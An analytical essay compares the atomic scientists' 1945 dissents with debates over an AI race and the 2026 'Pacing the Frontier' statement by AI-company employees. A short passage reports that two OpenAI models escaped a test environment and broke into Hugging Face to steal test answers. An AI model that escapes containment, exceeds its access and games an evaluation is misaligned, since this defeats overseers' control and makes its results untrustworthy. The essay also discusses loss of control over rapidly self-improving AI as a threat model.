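Futerman counts 31 mentions of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essays and six of "humanity". The enemy in the essays is mostly China, and only occasionally the AI itself. He argues that once officials adopt this view, it becomes nearly impossible to propose a pause or a joint international project, and cautious experts lose their influence, as the atomic scientists did.

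Szilard's own career fits this account quite well. In 1939 he won attention by warning of a German bomb, but by 1945 he could not get a hearing for restraint inside the programme his warning had helped to start. The word counts are weaker evidence, since an essay about geopolitics will mention national security often. Sears's cases also leave the direction of causation unclear, because governments that already distrust each other will talk more about national security and find it harder to agree. Better language would not have removed the disputes that defeated the Baruch Plan.

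Aschenbrenner's main answer rests on his forecast that the government will take over anyway once it sees what AI can do. He argues that it should therefore start early, while there is still time to secure the labs and choose competent people. He suggests Senate confirmation for key officials, because Congress as a whole did not know about the Manhattan Project. He also proposes sharing AI's peaceful benefits with other countries in return for limits on their projects.

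The forecast is open to doubt. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that electricity, steel and computing are all essential to armies, yet none had a Manhattan Project. The government mostly buys them from private firms. If AI turns out to be "intelligence on tap", an input to thousands of products, the government could buy it the same way. The Genesis Mission, with its company partners and long list of scientific problems, looks more like this arrangement than like Los Alamos. It also counts somewhat against Futerman, because the White House has adopted the language of a race without launching the project he fears.

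The Manhattan Project gives little reason to expect that a country with a lead would use it to slow down. When Germany surrendered, the United States had no rival close to a bomb, yet the work continued at full speed. The war with Japan explains much of that. But a government that has spent enormous sums to get ahead of China would also have reasons to keep going, and Aschenbrenner says little about what would make it stop.

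### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind the case for racing and use them to argue against it. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It could try to steal the results, which might erase the American lead, or attack the data centres before the project finished. Better security against theft would therefore make an attack more tempting. The United States could avoid both if China did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. The United States could also try to hide the project, but such huge facilities would be hard to hide. Or China might hold off because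 it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and leave no spare time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that would remain even if nobody attacked. AI could provide a decisive advantage only by improving very fast, which is when it would be hardest to control. Whoever controlled a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it at home, against the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

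They conclude that a race would be a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one country races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, about 11 per cent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, *p* would have to be above 50 per cent. This is why they think inspection could work without being perfect, as long as everyone agrees that a race would be terrible.

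The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends almost entirely on the value of 2 given to winning alone. If a government thinks winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint, it will race even against a rival it trusts completely. Aschenbrenner would probably put the value of an American victory much higher than 2. He thinks a lead would buy time for safety work, and that courts, elections and soldiers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American government and could do so again. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They grant that a country that put this risk at 10 per cent would go ahead if it saw a 20 per cent chance that China would build superintelligence otherwise. Their argument therefore doesn't settle the matter for someone who is optimistic about control, but it does show that such a person needs a good reason for the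 optimism.

Their hopes for inspection also depend on being able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work, which is difficult when the companies with the largest training runs also sell products to the public. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt and two co-authors make a related argument that the threat of sabotage will deter any country from trying to build superintelligence alone. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports objections from experts at RAND, a research institute, that cloud computing leaves no single site to disable and that rivals will struggle to see how far a software project has progressed. If they are right, inspectors would face the same problems.

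*The Manhattan Trap* cites neither the Franck Report nor the petition, but its reasoning about mistrust and the temptation to strike first is close to the Franck committee's. Missile submarines later made a first strike far less tempting. But if superintelligence could disable an enemy's nuclear forces, as Aschenbrenner expects, the danger the committee described could return.

### Who cites the documents themselves?

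Very few people in the AI debate cite the Franck Report. Martin and Halina use it to show how scientists foresaw the arms race but failed to influence how the government used their work. They say the report urged against any military use of the bomb, but the committee allowed for its use after a demonstration and with international and public approval. Zaidi and Dafoe also cite the report in their study of the Baruch Plan.

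The petition appears a little more often in popular arguments. A Common Dreams article quotes its warning that the first nation to use atomic energy for destruction might open the door to devastation "on an unimaginable scale". The article calls for replacing the race with a global effort to take technology out of military hands. It presents the petition as a plea not to use the bomb on Japan and leaves out the conditions under which the signers would have accepted its use. Belfield mentions those conditions and quotes the petition's warning about uncontrolled rival powers, but most of his argument concerns how the Manhattan Project began.

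Others invoke only Szilard or the Manhattan Project, as Aschenbrenner and Futerman do for opposite purposes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, also invoked Szilard when it released a study by Katja Grace. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that Grace wanted to check whether Szilard had foreseen nuclear weapons and reduced the danger, and whether his case held lessons for AI. Critics who say that the atomic scientists warned against an arms race are usually relying on the general story, which supports their argument better than the Franck Report and the Szilard petition do.

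### How well does the comparison fit?

The scientists who signed the Szilard petition had helped build the atomic bomb and were asking how their government should use it. Neither the petition nor the Franck Report asks the United States to stop the programme. AI critics want to prevent a race to build something that does not exist yet, so the comparable decision is whether to build the bomb at all, which was made between 1939 and 1942, when Szilard favoured going ahead. His later regrets may be a reason to doubt that choice, but the petition does not argue against it.

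Supporters of an AI race can also cite the Franck Report. The committee advised staying silent and continuing to build if there was no hope of an international agreement. Someone who thinks an agreement with China is hopeless could use that advice to argue for locking down the labs and extending the lead, but they would also have to accept the committee's view that secrecy would protect a lead for only a few years.

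Secrecy of that kind is hardly possible for AI anyway. A government could hide the bomb from the public until it used one, but AI companies have to sell their models, and each release shows the public what they can do. The committee's choice between a surprise attack, a demonstration and silence therefore has no close equivalent in AI.

Restraint would also sacrifice more with AI than with the bomb. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* calls the bomb "purely a device of death", while the same AI model may help with both medical research and weapons. Martin and Halina think AI has more in common with the electrical grid, which private firms built piece by piece and governments regulated later. Ord likewise warns that new technologies such as AI are not weapons in themselves, and that companies may matter more than national programmes. He wrote in 2022 that he hoped the same arms race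 would not develop, because the world was not on the brink of total war.

Some of Martin and Halina's other contrasts are now dated. In 2019 they wrote that no AI project came near the Manhattan Project's cost, about $30 billion in 2019 dollars, but Stargate has changed that. They also doubted that a crash programme could work in AI, because nobody understood the principles of intelligence as well as the bomb's builders understood the physics. Companies have since made AI far more capable, largely by using more computing power and data, without settling what intelligence is. Their point about the lack of a clear endpoint has held up better. Everyone on the Manhattan Project knew after the first test explosion that it had worked, but people still disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence, which makes an AI race harder to win and makes it harder to know when to stop.

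The materials differ too. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, according to Ord, although low-grade ore was too common for this advantage to last. A stolen bomb design was no use without uranium or plutonium, and separating the right kind of uranium took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. Someone who steals a finished AI model gets most of what its builders paid for and needs only enough chips to run it. Chips and large data centres are the closest equivalent to uranium, and governments can monitor them, but they matter most during training. The Franck Report's plan to account for every pound of uranium does not address a weapon that people can copy.

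Finally, a bomb does not act by itself, so the Franck committee and the petition's signers could assume it would stay where people put it. They worried about what governments would do with atomic energy. The Manhattan Project's closest parallel to the fear of losing control came in 1942, when some of its scientists wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Common Dreams and Katzke and Futerman both quote Compton's later recollection that accepting Nazi rule would have been better than risking the end of humanity. But the physicists could work out the answer from known physics before they tested anything. AI researchers have no comparable calculation for whether a superintelligence would stay under control, and the 1945 documents don't offer a way to settle that question.

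## What do the 1945 dissents suggest about protest by AI researchers?

Few protesters have had better access to power than the atomic scientists, but it did them little good. The analysts Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis studied why, and concluded that nobody can "reliably affect decision-making" without being the person who decides. On this view, fame, expertise and sound arguments are not enough, even with access to the president. A weaker version of the thesis is that anyone who wants to influence an institution needs to understand how it works and who makes its decisions.

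In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project, hoping this would make it easier to agree on controls later. Churchill was hostile. Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed with him and that Churchill would probably change his mind. The next month the two leaders agreed in writing to keep the project secret, continue developing the weapon after the war and put Bohr under surveillance.

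The weak version is hard to dispute. Roosevelt sympathized with Bohr but did not decide in his favor, and Szilard's petition arrived after officials considered the matter closed. The strong version is harder to defend. Szilard held no office when he got the government interested in a bomb in 1939, or when he helped slow the War Department's atomic energy bill in autumn 1945. But Burja and Lerangis say "reliably", and two successes in six years may not meet that standard.

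One reader of their work thought that the scientists had simply attempted something very hard, and that experts do better when their advice already suits officials' interests. The reader's examples include the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals. This view would explain why Szilard's 1939 warning got further than his 1945 request for restraint.

Haydn Belfield, who thinks the scientists were wrong to believe they were in a race, emphasizes secrecy more. Groves used it to shut scientists out of many decisions about the bomb's targets and use. Belfield adds that experts tend to conform when they fear losing a security clearance and the career that depends on it. He also thinks the scientists gave up their power too easily, since the project needed their advocacy to start and their work to succeed.

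A reader objected that the scientists had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that they had a second chance to use it, by leaving once they knew there was no race. He also cited the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Conant and the physicist Hans Bethe strongly opposed a crash programme to build one in 1949 but, by Belfield's account, kept working on it after the government overruled them.

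### Rotblat's resignation

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, resigned after a British colleague told him in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme to deter. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner who later became a whistleblower, writes that Rotblat was the only scientist to do so. Officials threatened to deport him if he revealed his reasons, in case others followed.

Rotblat had no special information, so other scientists at Los Alamos could have drawn the same conclusion. Many had joined because they feared a German bomb, and the fact that they stayed suggests that leaving a project is much harder than declining to join it. But the war with Japan gave them another reason to continue. Rotblat's departure did not slow the project, and because he stayed silent, it could not persuade anyone else.

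### Letters from inside the companies

AI employees have protested mostly through open letters. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter said that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except their companies. It said whistleblower laws were little help because they focus on illegal activity, and many AI risks are not yet regulated. The Hill reported that the letter asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to support "a culture of open criticism".

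Scientists in Chicago would have recognized those demands, since secrecy rules let Szilard complain only through official channels. Another letter, "We Will Not Be Divided" (February 2026), is closer in subject to Szilard's petition because it dealt with military use of AI.

The largest of these protests, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. The statement warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, with AI systems designing and training their own successors. AI could then advance too quickly for people to understand or control the results.

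The signers asked the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional tools the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They want the option because a company that slows down alone may fall behind less cautious rivals. Neutral, government-backed checks could show each company that the others were slowing down too. Some signers also mentioned competition law, which makes it risky for companies to coordinate on their own.

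The statement does not specify what the tools would be, and its signers disagree about when to use them. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon need an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, worried that many proposals for a pause would concentrate power in a few hands. The Met Lab's scientists were similarly divided over a demonstration, so a long list of names is weak evidence of what the signers would support next.

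### Who signed, and who helped

On the first day, akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the list, as *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,134 signers. Almost half worked at Anthropic, and 267 were anonymous. The total soon passed 1,200 and was above 1,300 by 4 August.

The researcher Andrew Trask roughly estimated the share of staff who signed by comparing the signatories of the letter with staff numbers from LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the share was 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind, or about 4 per cent across the three. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because the list includes people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer in its cloud business. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists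 of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause. So the statement was partly a protest by employees and partly lobbying by their employers.

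The statement opens by saying that AI could create "a dramatically better future", though this is "not guaranteed". Nate Soares of MIRI was glad that the statement existed but thought it badly understated the danger. He said that experts were really arguing over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation was 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. He wanted the signers to ask for the option to "stop" before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but thought the statement would have lost many signatures with it.

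Szilard made a similar compromise when he took the harshest language out of his petition. The number of signers rose only from 59 to 70, so the softer wording did not gain him much. *Pacing the Frontier* probably gained more from its compromise, since OpenAI would have found it hard to endorse a call to stop.

Another objection is that China would catch up while American companies held back. The statement calls for an international effort in response, and Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. But some signers share the worry. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, supported the statement on the understanding that the United States should keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advance. That condition would be hard to apply, because China could reasonably ask for the same assurance.

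*Pacing the Frontier* does not mention Szilard's petition, so the comparison in this table is an original one.

| | Szilard petition, July 1945 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | 70 people at one laboratory | More than 1,200 people, mostly at four rival companies |
| Addressee | President Truman | The US government, in public |
| Secrecy | Secret until the late 1950s | Public at once, but nearly a quarter of the first signers were anonymous |
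| Employers' stance | The army delayed it | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Timing | The day after the first bomb test | Before AI research is fully automated |
| Request | Limits on using a finished weapon | Tools for slowing development later |
| Result | It never reached Truman | Some lawmakers backed it or its aims; President Trump rejected a slowdown in September |

Publicity helped the 2026 statement reach officials, and it also let rival developers see that others wanted to slow down. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies all see that the others want to slow down too. Szilard's petition was secret, so it could not have had this effect. Soviet physicists did not know that anyone in Chicago wanted restraint, and even the staff at Oak Ridge had trouble seeing the text.

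### Washington's answer

Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement within a week, as he announced in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). On 3 September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called for coordinated pacing in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI behave as its developers intend (alignment science), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic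 researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Four days later Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. He committed Anthropic to permanently giving outside evaluators the same access to its systems as employees have. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* recounts that Altman and Elon Musk also spoke in favour of slowing down. It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused, since Amodei had signed the statement in July.

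Trump refused. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins". He said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Congress was divided and had not acted by mid-September. The Chinese foreign ministry objected to "fearmongering" after Amodei's essay, which had also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Later that month Trump still said he would leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his position even with Xi Jinping's.

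The slowdown Trump rejected went further than the July request for tools. His government had also shown that it could hold AI back when it wanted to. According to Nolan, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks that summer, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another.

These events count somewhat against the idea that secrecy was the main obstacle in 1945. The AI employees' case reached the White House with their employers' help and enormous publicity, and the president still turned down a slowdown. The explanation based on officials' interests fits these events better. Washington intervened over particular models that it saw as a security problem, but refused a general slowdown that it thought would help China. Only a few months have passed, though, and public pressure may take longer to work.

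### Who compares the two generations?

Several signers made their own nuclear comparisons. Leo Gao of OpenAI likened AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Alex Zhao, also at OpenAI, recalled that the Manhattan Project went ahead with its test despite fears of igniting the atmosphere, and he expected a race with China to lead people to take similar risks. He did not mention the calculations that had persuaded the physicists the test was safe.

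One reader of Mowshowitz's article compared protest by AI researchers to that of the physicists who signed a letter against nuclear weapons but "just didn't end up being a very important voice" despite having built the weapons. The reader argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers, as when OpenAI's staff got the board to bring back Altman in 2023. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, disagreed, arguing that politicians know they do not understand AI well and that a credible public warning makes it easier for them to justify acting.

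In September, the security executive John Strand cited a later episode, Szilard's 1950 description of a cobalt bomb that might make the Earth uninhabitable. Szilard had wanted to show where the technology could lead. Strand told TechRadar that AI was approaching a similar moment, and that limits would hold only once China, the United States and the main AI companies negotiated together. Michael Posner drew the parallel between the two generations of scientists in August, as did a Common Dreams essay on scientists' responsibility in December.

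### How much leverage do AI staff have?

AI employees are freer to speak than anyone at the Met Lab was. Coxon could explain his resignation publicly, while Rotblat had to hide his reasons. AI insiders also still know things the public doesn't. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased research system, so the public could not have judged it. Szilard told Teller that people with secret knowledge have a special duty to speak, and his reply applies to such systems even though most of the AI debate is public.

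AI researchers can also change employers more easily than the 1945 scientists could, and companies compete for their skills. Coxon, for example, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. But leaving can also intensify the race. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and started their own company in 2021, presenting it as more concerned with safety, and it is now OpenAI's chief rival. Resignations also remove worried people from discussions where they could object. Belfield's advice to threaten to leave would work better if many people at several companies made the threat together.

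But AI researchers, unlike the Met Lab scientists, can own shares in the projects they work on, which gives them a financial reason not to protest. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, which he said removed any motive to talk up the company's value (Mills 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He still owned a stake in OpenAI. Both companies were preparing to go public, so colleagues who stayed had a great deal to lose from a slowdown. Coxon also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pressing ahead, though he had not seen the company compromise on safety.

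Company backing brought the July statement senior signers and a hearing in Washington, and it probably made signing safer. But the statement asks nothing of the companies, unlike "Right to Warn", which asked them to give up control over what their staff could say. Company support also makes the warning easier to dismiss. Garekar reports that Trump and his allies called the companies' concerns overblown or self-serving. Employees can partly answer that charge by asking for measures that would burden their employers now, such as outside inspections, which Amodei has promised at Anthropic.

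Even the companies' leaders cannot do what the July statement envisages. Amodei can decide what Anthropic builds, but not what OpenAI or a Chinese company builds. This is a problem for the strong version of Burja and Lerangis's thesis, because being a decision-maker is not enough when rivals make their own decisions.

Mowshowitz thinks the employees will probably lose leverage over time, and urges them to speak up now. Automation is one possible cause. By June 2026 Anthropic's AI was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and if AI takes over the research as well, the companies will need fewer of the people who signed. The Chicago scientists were already needed less by July 1945, because their laboratory had done most of its part and the army could finish the bombs without them.
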